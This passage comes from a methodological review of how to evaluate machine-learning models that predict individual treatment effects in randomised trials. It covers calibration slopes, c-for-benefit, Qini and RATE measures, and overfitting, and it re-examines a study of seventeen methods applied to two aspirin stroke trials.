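where τ̂(X) is the predicted effect. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, gave these effects the name GATES. They also recommend comparing the average characteristics of the most and least affected groups, which tells a clinician who the supposed winners are. Nothing forces the groups to come out in rising order, as *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) makes explicit. If the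 high group gains less than the middle one, either the ranking is wrong or chance has intervened.

Chance often affects how closely observed effects match predicted ones. Each group's observed gain in the example has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the low group runs from roughly −2 to 8. Dividing the same trial into ten groups would raise the standard error to 4.4. A reviewer who cares about one decision may therefore learn more from two groups, split at the decision threshold, than from ten.

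Group averages can also mask differences between patients. The middle group's average gain matches its prediction of 4 points exactly, but half of its patients might gain 8 and the other half nothing. Even a perfect match does not prove that a model is useful, because a model that predicted 4 points for every patient would be perfectly calibrated in this trial but unable to tell patients apart.

### The calibration slope

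Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that without strong assumptions, no general machine-learning method can promise accurate estimates of the whole CATE function, let alone valid confidence intervals for it. They therefore treat the predictions as a rough proxy and test simpler features of the true effect, which the trial can estimate however the predictions arose. One such feature is the best linear predictor, the straight line that best relates true effects to predicted ones:

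τ(x) ≈ β₁ + β₂ · (τ̂(x) − average of τ̂).

The first coefficient is the average effect. The second is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. With three equal groups it is a short calculation, using each prediction's distance from the average prediction of 4.67:

β₂ = [(−3.67 × 3) + (−0.67 × 4) + (4.33 × 5)] / [3.67² + 0.67² + 4.33²] = 8 / 32.67 ≈ 0.24.

The fitted line has a slope of about 0.25, so for each extra point of predicted gain, patients gain about a quarter of a point more. A slope between 0 and 1 means that the predicted differences between patients are too large, which is the usual result of overfitting. A slope above 1 means that they are too small. A slope of 0 means that the predictions have no linear relation to the effects, and a negative slope means that patients with higher predicted gains tend to gain less. The fitted line can also be used to correct the predictions,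 changing 1, 4 and 9 to 3.1, 3.8 and 5.1. The corrected model then needs to be tested on new patients.

With real data, the analyst doesn't need groups to estimate the slope. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, describe a score for each patient whose average equals the treatment effect. In the sign convention used here, it is

Γᵢ = (1 − tᵢ)·Yᵢ / (1 − π) − tᵢ·Yᵢ / π,

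where π is the share of patients assigned to treatment. When π is one half, an untreated patient who dies scores +2, a treated patient who dies scores −2, and survivors score 0. In the low group, 100 untreated and 85 treated deaths give (200 − 170)/1,000, which is the observed gain of 3 points. A regression of these scores on the predictions yields the slope. The scores are very noisy, so analysts usually subtract what an outcome model already explains. In a trial this leaves the result unbiased even if the outcome model is wrong, because the analyst knows π. In observational data both parts need estimating, the score works only if at least one of the two estimates is good, and an unrecorded confounder still distorts the "observed" effects.

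The slope of 0.24 has a standard error of 0.42 in this trial, so its confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.1. That interval includes both 1, the perfect slope, and 0, which would mean the predictions are useless. The trial would need about 7,400 patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out a slope of 1. It would need about 70,000 to have the same chance of showing that the slope is above 0, because the true gains differ so little between patients.

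Even a precisely estimated slope can mislead, because a straight line can't show a curved relationship between predicted and observed effects. If the three groups had gained 3.5, 0 and 10.5 points, the average gain would match the average prediction and the slope would be exactly 1, but the middle group would have gained nothing from the drug despite a predicted gain of 4 points.

Some papers report a slope on the log-odds scale instead. Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*, fit a logistic regression to the test data, which for treated patients reads

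logit P(Y = 1) = β₀ + β₁·δ(x) + logit g₀(x),

where δ(x) is the predicted effect on the log-odds scale and g₀(x) is the risk without treatment. The ideal values are 0 for β₀ and 1 for β₁. The result depends on a good estimate of g₀, which the analyst must obtain from the new data. It also answers a different question. A model that assumes one relative effect for everyone has no variation in δ(x), so it has no log-odds slope at all, even if its predicted absolute benefits vary widely. For a decision that turns on percentage points, a reviewer should ask for the slope in percentage points.

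### Calibration curves and the size of the error

A calibration curve replaces the straight line with a flexible one. It plots the average true effect among patients with the same predicted effect d,

γ(d) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | τ̂(X) = d],

and a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal, where γ(d) = d. Maas, Kent and colleagues (2023), in *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect*, estimate the curve from matched pairs. They match each untreated patient with the treated patient whose recorded characteristics are most similar. The pair's observed effect is 1 if only the untreated patient dies, −1 if only the treated patient dies, and 0 otherwise. Its predicted effect is the untreated patient's predicted risk without treatment minus the treated patient's predicted risk with it. A local regression then smooths the observed effects into a curve.

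Three statistics summarise the vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal. E-average-for-benefit is the mean distance, E50-for-benefit the median and E90-for-benefit the 90th percentile. In the three-group example, the distances are 2, 0 and 4 points, so the statistics are 2, 2 and 4. They measure the size of the prediction errors in units a doctor can use, but not their direction, which the plot shows. They also give no extra weight to errors near the decision threshold.

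Maas and colleagues tested the statistics on simulated outcomes for participants in the Diabetes Prevention Program trial. The model that generated the outcomes had an average error of 0.2 points. Deliberately distorted versions, which exaggerated the treatment effect, the differences in risk or the differences in effect, had average errors of at least 4.3 points. The researchers also adapted the Brier score, an average squared error, to the three possible results of a pair. This score was almost the same for the correct model (0.218) and the best distorted version (0.220), because a pair's result depends mostly on chance, which no model could predict.

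To get these clean contrasts, they copied the matched pairs 300 times over. A real test set leaves the chance variation in, and any measure that ignores the sign of an error counts that variation as miscalibration. Xu and Yadlowsky analyse this problem for the expected calibration error,

θ = E[(γ(τ̂(X)) − τ̂(X))²].

In the example, θ is (4 + 0 + 16)/3, or 6.7, and its square root is 2.6 points. But chance differences between the arms add about 5.9 to the simple estimate of θ. The example model would therefore appear to be off by about 3.5 points on average, and even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to be off by about 2.4.

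Their correction multiplies two error estimates that do not share the same noise:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Γᵢ − τ̂ᵢ)·(γ̂₋ᵢ − τ̂ᵢ),

where γ̂₋ᵢ is the average score of the other patients in patient i's group. Luck in the patient's own outcome affects only the first factor, so on average it cancels. Xu and Yadlowsky also advise against testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated, since no model is, and a small trial will fail to reject the idea. They recommend choosing a tolerable error in advance and asking whether the data rule out anything larger. This puts the burden of proof on the model.

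### A calibration check without matching or smoothing

Curves depend on choices about matching, bins and smoothing. Sadatsafavi and colleagues, who first posted their method in December 2025, avoid these choices by adding up errors. The simpler of their two versions has four steps:

1. Order the test patients from the smallest predicted effect to the largest.
2. Among the first k patients, multiply k by the difference in death rates between the arms. This estimates the number of deaths that treating all k would avoid, Bₖ.
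3. Subtract the number the model predicts and divide by the size of the trial: Cₖ = (Bₖ − Στ̂ᵢ)/n, with the sum running over the same k patients.
4. Plot Cₖ as k grows. For a calibrated model it wanders around zero.

In the three-group example, the running error rises to +0.67 points after the low group, stays there through the middle group and falls to −0.67 by the end of the high group. This rise and fall is characteristic of an overfitted model, which underestimates the benefit of treatment for patients with low predictions and overestimates it for those with high ones. The final value is the mean calibration error. The largest absolute value of the running error, written C*, measures how far the errors accumulate. It is smaller than the error in the high group because it averages that error over the whole trial.

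A formal test combines how far the path ends from zero with how far it strays from the straight line between its start and end. The other version of the method relies on predicted risks without treatment and gives false positives when those risks are wrong. The version above has less mathematical theory to support it, but its error rates stayed at the intended level in simulations. Both versions had limited power with 500 patients, detected pronounced miscalibration with 2,500, and performed well with 10,000.

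The researchers applied the method to GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. They built models of the benefit of tissue plasminogen activator over streptokinase from patients outside the United States and tested them on 17,168 American patients:

| Model built from | Mean calibration error | Largest cumulative error (C*) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,342 patients | 0.45 points | 0.56 points | 0.055 |
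| A random tenth of them | 2.12 points | 3.25 points | < 0.0001 |

The second model clearly fails. Its mean error was 2.12 points and the observed average benefit was 1.2, so it predicted harm on average. Sadatsafavi and colleagues find the first model's results compatible with calibration, though they warn that a high p-value in a modest sample is not evidence of calibration. Their reading seems generous, because the model's error of 0.45 points is more than a third of the average benefit.

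### C-for-benefit

C-for-benefit measures ranking instead of size. David van Klaveren and colleagues introduced it in *The proposed 'concordance-statistic for benefit' provided a useful metric* (2018), as a counterpart to the C-statistic for risk. The analyst matches treated with untreated patients who have similar predicted benefits, and records each pair's observed effect as 1, 0 or −1. The analyst then compares every pair with every other pair. Comparisons between pairs with the same observed effect don't count. Among the rest,

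c-for-benefit = (concordant comparisons + ½ × tied comparisons) / all comparisons that count,

where a comparison is concordant if the pair with the larger observed effect also has the larger predicted effect, and tied if the predictions are equal. Here are six pairs, two from each group in the example:

| Pair | Predicted gain | Untreated patient | Treated patient | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
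| A | 1 | Survived | Died | −1 |
| B | 1 | Survived | Survived | 0 |
| C | 4 | Survived | Survived | 0 |
| D | 4 | Died | Survived | 1 |
| E | 9 | Died | Survived | 1 |
| F | 9 | Died | Died | 0 |

Six pairs allow 15 comparisons. Four drop out because the observed effects are equal (B with C, B with F, C with F, and D with E). Of the other 11, seven are concordant, one (D with F) is discordant, and three have tied predictions (A with B, C with D, and E with F). Each tie counts as half, so C-for-benefit is (7 + 1.5)/11, or 0.77.

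C-for-benefit would be the same if the model had predicted gains of 10, 40 and 90 points, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. It therefore does not detect the errors in size that calibration measures detect.

Van Klaveren supports c-for-benefit by comparing models that perform similarly on ordinary measures. The SYNTAX score II predicts four-year mortality after bypass surgery and after stenting in people with complex coronary artery disease. Its C-statistic for risk was 0.725, hardly better than the 0.719 of a model without treatment interactions. C-for-benefit separated the two models more clearly, at 0.590 against 0.552. In a second comparison, between two versions of a model for stroke treatment, the c-for-benefit scores were almost equal, at 0.584 and 0.578.

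In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, van Klaveren and colleagues reported that between four and ten years after the procedure, the SYNTAX score II still predicted mortality well but did not predict the benefit of surgery over stenting, and they set out to build a replacement.

### Why a correct model scores far below 1

The c-for-benefit of 0.77 is that high by chance, because it comes from only six pairs. In a very large trial with the example's death rates and closely matched pairs, it would approach 0.51, even though the model ranks the three groups in the correct order. If the drug's true gains were exactly the 1, 4 and 9 points that the model predicts, it would be 0.53.

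Chance determines most of what happens in a pair. In the high group, where the true gain is 5 points, only the untreated patient dies in 17% of pairs, only the treated patient dies in 12%, and the two have the same outcome in 71%. In the low group, the figures are 16.6%, 13.6% and 69.8%. A pair from the high group therefore shows more benefit than a pair from the low group only slightly more often than the reverse, and no model can improve on that. A C-statistic for risk is less affected because patients' risks often differ by tens of percentage points, while treatment effects rarely do.

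Larger differences in treatment effect raise the highest score a model can achieve, but by less than one might expect. In the diabetes simulation by Maas and colleagues, effects ranged from a harm of 1.7 points in one group to a benefit of 36.1 points in another, but even the model that generated the data scored 0.639.

Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination*, specified 20 distributions of treatment effects, most with an average near zero, and calculated the scores of a model that predicts every patient's CATE exactly. Its C-for-benefit ranged from 0.537 to 0.977. The two highest scores came from populations in which treatment was almost certain to help many patients and almost certain to harm many others. The model scored poorly when benefits and harms were all small, which Bouvier and colleagues note is common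 in randomised trials.

They found a worse problem with a rival measure, the concentration of benefit. When the average effect is positive or zero, it is

C_b = 1 − E[τ] / E[max(τ, τ′)],

where τ and τ′ are the effects for two patients drawn at random. For true gains of 3, 4 and 5 points, C_b is 1 − 4/4.44, or 0.1. If the gains were −1, 0 and 1, the patients would differ by exactly as much, but the average would be zero and C_b would jump to 1, its maximum. In eight of the 20 distributions it equalled 1, including some where nearly all effects were close to zero. A high concentration of benefit therefore says little unless the average effect is well away from zero.

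Readers can therefore judge a c-for-benefit of 0.55 only by comparing it with the score that a correct model would reach in the same patients.

### The dispute over matching

Hoogland and colleagues object that c-for-benefit was introduced as a calculation, without a definition of the quantity it estimates. They define that quantity as the probability that the model correctly orders two patients with different effects, and find that the matching distorts it.

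Suppose the model predicts that a drug will lower a 75-year-old's risk from 40% to 36% and a 55-year-old's from 10% to 6%. Both have a predicted benefit of 4 points, so matching on predicted benefit can pair them. If the older patient is the untreated one, the expected difference in their outcomes is 40% − 6%, or 34 points. If the younger one is untreated, it is 10% − 36%, or −26 points. Both figures mostly reflect the patients' different prognoses rather than the drug's effect. This adds noise, which tends to pull the score towards 0.5.

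Maas and colleagues use a version that matches patients on their characteristics and compares the observed and predicted differences for each pair. If the same two patients are paired, the model now predicts a 34-point difference and is scored as correct, but only because it predicts that older patients die more often. Hoogland and colleagues found this version too optimistic in simulations. The same objection applies to the E-for-benefit statistics, which use the same pairs.

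Bouvier and colleagues cite evidence that c-for-benefit is not a proper scoring rule, which means that the best possible model does not always get the best score. For example, suppose that a treatment saves 90% of one type of patient and kills the other 10%, a net gain of 80 percentage points. It saves 85% of a second type and leaves the rest unaffected, a net gain of 85 points. A correct model ranks the second type higher. But if we draw one patient of each type, the second gains more only when treatment kills the first, which happens 10% of the time. The first gains more when treatment saves the first and leaves the second unaffected, which happens 13.5% of the time. With equal numbers of each type, the correct model scores 0.46, below the 0.50 of random guessing. Few treatments have effects this large, so such a reversal is unlikely in practice, but it is a reason to be cautious when comparing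 close scores.

The score also depends on the mix of patients saved and patients killed by treatment that produces a given CATE, and no trial can observe that mix. Different mixes imply different chances that one patient gains more than another, which changes the value of the quantity that Hoogland and colleagues define. Bouvier and colleagues assume that a patient's two potential outcomes are independent given their risks, but acknowledge that this will often be untrue.

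To avoid matching, Hoogland and colleagues propose a model-based c-for-benefit. The analyst fits an outcome model to the test data and uses it to calculate P₍ₖₗ₎, the probability that patient k gains more than patient l. This happens if treatment saves k but not l, or if it leaves k unaffected and kills l. The score is

Σ P₍ₖₗ₎ · [1(τ̂ₖ > τ̂ₗ) + ½·1(τ̂ₖ = τ̂ₗ)] / Σ P₍ₖₗ₎,

summed over all ordered pairs of different patients, where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The figures of 0.51 and 0.53 above come from this formula, with the true risks filled in. The formula can thus supply the missing benchmark as well as the score: here the model achieves 0.51, and it would have achieved 0.53 if its own predictions were true.

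The method relies on the new outcome model instead of observed outcomes, so if that model is wrong, the score will be wrong too. It also assumes that potential outcomes are independent, and it needs predicted risks, which some effect models don't provide.

In simulated test sets of 1,000 patients, the typical error was about 0.024 for the model-based score and about 0.028 for the original c-for-benefit. The improvement is modest, and both errors are large compared with the differences that papers report. Two models tested on the same patients share some of the error, but a gap of 0.006, like the one between the two stroke models, is still weak evidence that one is better.

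The choice of c-for-benefit version can determine whether a model appears to rank patients better or worse than chance, which is 0.5. Hoogland and colleagues fitted three models to the 3,035 patients in the Third International Stroke Trial, and all three predicted outcomes about equally well, with C-statistics between 0.82 and 0.83. For one of them, a causal forest, they calculated four versions of c-for-benefit with the same correction for overfitting. The original version gave 0.486, the version with predicted pair differences 0.459, a version matched on risk without treatment 0.502, and the model-based version 0.537.

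### Qini curves and rank-weighted effects

Another family of ranking measures needs no pairs. Suppose that a hospital can treat only a fraction u of its patients and picks those with the highest predicted effects. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, define the targeting operator characteristic, or TOC, as the extra benefit per treated patient compared with treating everyone:

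TOC(u) = average effect among the top fraction u − average effect among all patients.

The Qini curve multiplies this by u to give the extra benefit per patient in the whole population, compared with treating the same number of patients at random.

| Fraction treated | Average gain among the treated | TOC | Qini curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 5.0 points | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Top two thirds | 4.5 points | 0.5 | 0.33 |
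| Everyone | 4.0 points | 0.0 | 0.00 |

In a population of 3,000, treating the top third prevents 50 deaths, and treating a random third prevents 40. The difference of 10 deaths per 3,000 people is the 0.33 percentage points in the table.

A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, condenses the whole curve into one number:

RATE = ∫ α(u)·TOC(u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

With α(u) = 1, the result is the area under the TOC curve, or AUTOC, which is 0.64 points in the example. With α(u) = u, it is the Qini coefficient, which is 0.22 points. Both are zero if the ranking is unrelated to the effects. AUTOC gives much more weight to the patients at the very top, as *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) also notes, so it suits a treatment that greatly helps a small minority. The Qini coefficient gives equal weight to both ends of the ranking and suits differences spread across the whole population.

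These measures are easier to interpret than c-for-benefit because they are in percentage points of benefit and come directly from comparing randomised arms. Yadlowsky and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for them. Because they use only how each method ranks patients, an analyst can compare a treatment-effect model with a simple risk score or a doctor's rule of thumb on equal terms.

RATE and the TOC depend only on how the model ranks patients, so they don't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A positive RATE also doesn't show that anyone should go untreated. In the example, the ranking is correct, but every group should receive the drug if the треatment threshold is 2 points. These measures need as much data as any other test of effect modification. In a trial of 3,000 patients, the TOC of 1 point for the top third has a standard error of about 2 points.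 When Yadlowsky and colleagues applied RATE to the SPRINT and ACCORD-BP blood pressure trials, they found no significant evidence that effects varied between patients.

### The smallest set to ask for

Different measures can favour different models. *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (Roblin, Cournède and Michiels, 2025) compared survival models on cancer trials. Neural networks had the best calibration, and interaction forests had the highest c-for-benefit. In one trial, of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, following the recommendations of a causal survival forest gave the greatest estimated benefit. The analysis plan should specify the measure, because researchers who choose it after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favours their model.

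Some current papers already combine measures. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* (2026), on a kidney disease, uses RATE, c-for-benefit and a calibration check. A reviewer can manage with four results, each with a confidence interval and each from patients who played no part in building the model:

- **The average predicted effect and the average observed effect**, with a note of any adjustment the analysts made to the model using the test data.
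- **Sorted-group effects**, with the number of patients and events in each arm of each group and one boundary at the decision threshold.
- **The calibration slope in percentage points.**
- **One ranking measure**, preferably AUTOC or the Qini coefficient. If the paper gives c-for-benefit instead, it should state how the analysts matched patients and what a correct model would have scored.

If a paper can report only one of these, the most useful is the observed treatment effect in each group of patients sorted by predicted effect. Readers can use these group effects to roughly estimate the average, slope and ranking, and can see directly how treatment affected the patients whom the model would leave untreated. A calibration curve or a plot of cumulative errors is worth adding in a trial with several thousand patients, where a bend in the relationship between predicted and observed effects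 might be visible.

For outcomes that take time to occur, the paper must also define the benefit. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* (Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) lists several definitions, including the difference in the chance of surviving to a fixed date and the difference in average survival time up to that date. Predicted and observed effects must use the same definition, and the analysis has to allow for patients whose follow-up ended early.

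Ordinary confidence intervals can be too narrow when the results come from validation folds instead of a separate test set. None of the four gives the policy value, which is the average outcome if doctors followed the model's advice.

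## Comparing performance on training data and validation data

An analyst can compare training patients with held-out patients on the four results recommended at the end of the previous section. The gap shows how much of the model's apparent success comes from overfitting, and it can be very large. When researchers tried 17 methods on two stroke trials, some ranked their training patients by benefit almost perfectly, but none ranked new patients reliably better than chance.

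### How to run the comparison

1. Divide the patients at random, for example two thirds for training and one third held out, with the treatment arms balanced in each part.
2. Run the whole modelling procedure on the training part alone, including the choice of variables and settings.
3. Predict the effect for every patient in both parts, and calculate the same measures in the same way for each part.
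4. Repeat with at least 100 new random splits, and report how both sets of results vary.
5. Shuffle the treatment labels among the patients and run everything again. Shuffling removes any real effect, so whatever ranking ability the training results still show comes from overfitting.

In the three-group example from the previous section, the model predicted gains of 1, 4 and 9 points, and new patients gained 3, 4 and 5. If the training patients had gained exactly what the model predicted, the difference between the high and low groups would shrink from 8 points in training to 2 in the held-out patients, and the calibration slope would fall from 1 to about 0.24. The held-out results estimate how the model will perform. Comparing them with the training results helps to explain that performance, because it shows that three quarters of the difference between the groups in training was due to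 overfitting.

Repeating the split averages out the chance effects of any one division, but the results still depend on chance in the trial's own data. Suppose older and younger patients gained the same amount in the trial as a whole. If the older patients in the training two thirds gained 2 points more than the younger ones, the older patients in the remaining third must have gained about 4 points less than the younger ones there, because the difference across the whole trial is zero. A model can therefore rank held-out patients in the wrong order even when the method is sound. For the same reason, 1,000 splits of one trial are not 1,000 independent tests, and the spread of their results is not a confidence interval.

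### Why a training score can be nearly perfect

Suppose a drug has no effect, and 60 of the 100 patients in each arm die. An analyst fits one random forest to the treated patients and another to the untreated. A forest predicts a patient's risk by averaging the outcomes of similar patients, and for a training patient this average includes the patient's own outcome. If that outcome carries 40% of the weight, the predicted risk with the drug for a treated patient who died is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%. The other forest was not trained on this patient and predicts a risk of 60% without the drug, so the model predicts that the drug raises this patient's risk by 16 percentage points.

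| Training patients | Number | Predicted risk without drug | Predicted risk with drug | Predicted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, survived | 40 | 60% | 36% | 24 points |
| Untreated, died | 60 | 76% | 60% | 16 points |
| Treated, died | 60 | 60% | 76% | −16 points |
| Untreated, survived | 40 | 36% | 60% | −24 points |

To calculate c-for-benefit, the analyst matches treated with untreated patients in order of predicted benefit, from highest to lowest. In the first 40 pairs, the treated patient survived and the untreated patient died, which looks like benefit. In the next 20, both patients died. In the last 40, the treated patient died and the untreated patient survived, which looks like harm. Observed benefit follows the same order as predicted benefit, so c-for-benefit is 1 even though the drug does nothing. For new patients, both forests predict a 60% risk of death, so every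 predicted benefit is zero and c-for-benefit is 0.5.

### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

The most thorough comparison on real data is *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025). The *American Journal of Epidemiology* published a revised version in March 2026 as *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*. The study used two large randomised trials of aspirin given soon after a stroke. The International Stroke Trial (IST) enrolled 19,435 patients and compared 300 mg of aspirin a day for two weeks with no aspirin. The Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (CAST) enrolled 21,106 and compared 160 mg a day for four weeks with placebo. In both trials, aspirin reduced the number of patients who were dead or dependent on others by about 13 per 1,000.

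The 17 methods included T-learners and S-learners built on regression and on trees, several kinds of causal forest, and two neural networks. Each method used 16 characteristics recorded in both trials, including age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and eight neurological deficits. Analyses of IST alone used three more. Within each trial, the researchers trained the models on a random two thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining third. They repeated the split 100 or 1,000 times for many methods. They also trained models on IST's European patients and tested them on the others.

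This table gives c-for-benefit for seven of the methods in IST, where the outcome was death or dependency at six months. The last two columns give a second measure, the calibration-based pseudo R-squared. It sorts patients into groups by predicted effect and compares the model's average error in those groups with the error from assigning everyone the trial's average effect:

pseudo R² = 1 − (error of the model's predictions) / (error of the average effect).

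A perfect model scores 1. A model that predicts no better than the average effect scores 0, and one with errors twice as large scores −1.

| Method | C-for-benefit, training | C-for-benefit, held out | Pseudo R², training | Pseudo R², held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests (T-learner) | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.25 | −5.86 |
| Boosted trees with treatment as an input (S-learner) | 0.682 | 0.493 | 0.32 | −3.07 |
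| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| X-learner with Bayesian trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Separate logistic regressions (T-learner) | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Logistic regression with treatment as an input (S-learner) | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.14 | −0.64 |

(An X-learner uses outcome models to fill in each patient's missing potential outcome, then models the resulting differences. A Bayesian causal forest shrinks differences in treatment effect more strongly than differences in prognosis.)

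Across the 17 methods, training scores ranged from 0.507 to 0.972, while held-out scores ranged only from 0.491 to 0.524, with an average of 0.501. The tables give no confidence intervals. In simulations by Hoogland and colleagues, c-for-benefit had a typical error of about 0.028 with 1,000 test patients. With the roughly 6,000 held-out patients in IST, the error should be about 0.011, so chance could account for nearly all the variation in the held-out scores.

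Two checks researchers often rely on would have missed the problem. The methods predicted outcomes well, and for most of them the spread of predicted effects looked the same in training and held-out patients. Comparing the spreads doesn't use the held-out patients' outcomes, so it can't show whether their predicted effects are right.

### What the patterns mean

The separate random forests show the pattern from the no-effect example. Their score of 0.972 reflects the training patients' own outcomes, and they ranked held-out patients no better than chance. The separate logistic regressions also ranked held-out patients no better than chance, even though the gap between their training and held-out scores was much smaller, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how badly a model will do. Pseudo R-squared does distinguish the two methods. For held-out patients, the regressions' errors were 2.7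 times as large as those from using the average effect, and the forests' were 6.9 times as large.

The causal forest overfitted less. Its pseudo R-squared was close to zero in both the training and validation data, so it did about as well as assigning everyone the average effect.

The Bayesian causal forest scored 0.524 on both the training and held-out data, but the lack of a gap doesn't show that the model is useful, because a model that predicts the same benefit for every patient has no gap either. Its held-out score was the highest of the 17, and the highest of many scores is often this far above 0.5 by chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in CAST, the same method scored 0.526 on the training data and 0.509 on the held-out data.

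In CAST, the pseudo R-squared of the X-learner with Bayesian trees fell from 0.59 on training data to −2.66 on validation data. In IST, it held steady at 0.43, which makes the model look like the best candidate in the table. A reviewer who saw only the IST result might have accepted it.

### Why the model-based score barely moved

Chen and colleagues also reported the model-based c-for-benefit, which hardly changed between training and held-out patients. It was 0.553 in training and 0.551 in the held-out third for the separate logistic regressions, and 0.615 and 0.613 for separate boosted-tree models. A reader could take this for stable performance.

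The likely explanation is that this score never used the held-out patients' outcomes. The stroke study seems to have used each model's own predicted risks in place of the new outcome model that Hoogland and colleagues fit to the test data. The published version describes the score as unusable for methods that estimate effects directly, which makes sense only if the predicted risks come from the model being tested. Calculated this way, the score is the benchmark described in the previous section, the c-for-benefit the model would achieve if its own predictions were true. It rises when a model predicts large differences between patients, whether or not those differences exist.

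The separate random forests were an exception. Their model-based score fell from 0.718 to 0.616, because each training patient's own outcome affects that patient's prediction, making predictions more extreme for training patients than for new ones. The score can also rise in new data. For separate boosted-tree models, it rose from 0.628 in CAST to 0.679 in IST, while the ordinary c-for-benefit fell from 0.803 to 0.504.

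### Merging and crossing the trials

For three further tests, the researchers switched the outcome to death, which both trials had recorded at similar times (within 14 days in IST and within four weeks in CAST). They merged the trials and split the combined data, then trained models on each trial and tested them on the other.

| Training data | Test data | C-for-benefit, training | C-for-benefit, test |
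|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of IST | Rest of IST | 0.507 to 0.972 | 0.491 to 0.524 |
| Two thirds of CAST | Rest of CAST | 0.502 to 0.963 | 0.492 to 0.514 |
| Two thirds of merged data | Rest of merged data | 0.500 to 0.998 | 0.479 to 0.515 |
| IST | CAST | 0.495 to 0.998 | 0.480 to 0.529 |
| CAST | IST | 0.500 to 0.994 | 0.488 to 0.518 |

The cross-trial scores provide little evidence about whether treatment effects differ between Chinese patients and others. The trials used different doses and follow-up times, and their patients differed in age, stroke severity and type of stroke, so even a good model might have lost accuracy when tested on another trial. But these models had already failed on held-out patients from their own trials, so they had not shown any predictive ability that could be lost.

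The highest score in the crossed tests, 0.529, came from the S-learner with logistic regression, which had scored only 0.503 on its own training data. When a model scores higher on new patients than on its training patients, the improvement is probably due to chance. The same method scored 0.500 when the training and test datasets were swapped.

Pseudo R-squared shows the same inconsistency. Across the five tests, the study reports 74 values for test patients. Only seven are above zero, meaning the method did better than the average effect, and each of the seven comes from a different method.

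In all three analyses of early death, penalised logistic regression scored 0.500 in training data and 0.500 or 0.501 in test data. The researchers recorded this as a failure to estimate valid effects, presumably because the penalty removed all or nearly all variation in the predicted effect between patients. But if aspirin's effect on early death hardly varies, the same effect for everyone was the best prediction any of the methods produced.

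### Did the methods fail, or was there nothing to find?

The preprint concluded that the methods "struggle to reliably estimate" effects even in the population they were trained on, and suggested overfitting or inadequate design as the cause. Both versions treat scores closer to 1 as better and criticize the methods because none scored consistently close to 1, but the methods could not have met that standard on c-for-benefit.

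Suppose that 60% of patients are dead or dependent without aspirin, and that aspirin lowers this risk by 2.6 points in half of them and not at all in the other half. The average benefit is then 1.3 points, as in the trials. Although the effect varies a lot relative to that average, a model that sorted every patient into the correct half would have a c-for-benefit of only about 0.51. If aspirin instead lowered the risk by 6.3 points in half the patients and raised it by 3.7 points in the rest, the correct model would still score only 0.53. A held-out score near 0.5 therefore does little to distinguish a poor model from a perfect one.

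Both trials were also too small to detect differences of a plausible size. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a difference of 2.6 points between two halves with 80% power requires about 45,000 patients, more than IST and CAST enrolled together. The held-out third of IST had about an 18% chance of detecting a difference that size. For an 80% chance, the true difference would have to be about 7 points, more than five times the average benefit.

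Differences in baseline risk would not make the benefit vary much between patients either. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) reports that the proportion of IST patients dead or dependent at six months ranged from 32% to 80% between countries. An average benefit of 1.3 percentage points at a risk of 60% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.95. If that ratio applied to everyone, the benefit would be 1.2 points at a risk of 32%, 1.3 points at 60% and 0.9 points at 80%. A correct model would then predict a benefit of about one point for nearly all of these patients.

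Armendariz and Huber also tested whether aspirin's effect differed between countries among patients with the same recorded characteristics, using 18,189 IST patients from 31 countries. Their main analysis found weak evidence that it did (p = 0.046). That evidence disappeared (p = 0.706) when they excluded more of the patients whose characteristics were rare in their country, though this left much less data. In their simulations with 8,000 patients, the test's false-positive rate was 8% instead of the intended 5%, which further weakens the first result. The test is designed to detect the influence of unrecorded factors that differ between countries, so it can't show whether the effect varies with age or blood pressure.

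The published version of the stroke study adds a paragraph on treatments whose effects vary little or not at all, and acknowledges that varying predictions do not prove that effects vary. It argues that aspirin's effect probably does vary, citing evidence that the drug inhibits clotting less in postmenopausal women than in men. This is weak support, because a difference in clotting may not lead to a measurable difference in death or dependency.

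### What the study's own simulations add

Chen and colleagues simulated trials of 20,000 patients in which the treatment effect varied with 20 recorded characteristics. Several regression methods estimated the effects accurately and performed the same way in training and held-out patients. Causal forests and separate random forests did poorly, and their results differed between the two sets of patients. The simulated effects followed the logistic form used in the regressions, which gave those methods an advantage. Still, the result shows that methods of this kind can work in a trial of this size when strong effect modifiers are recorded.

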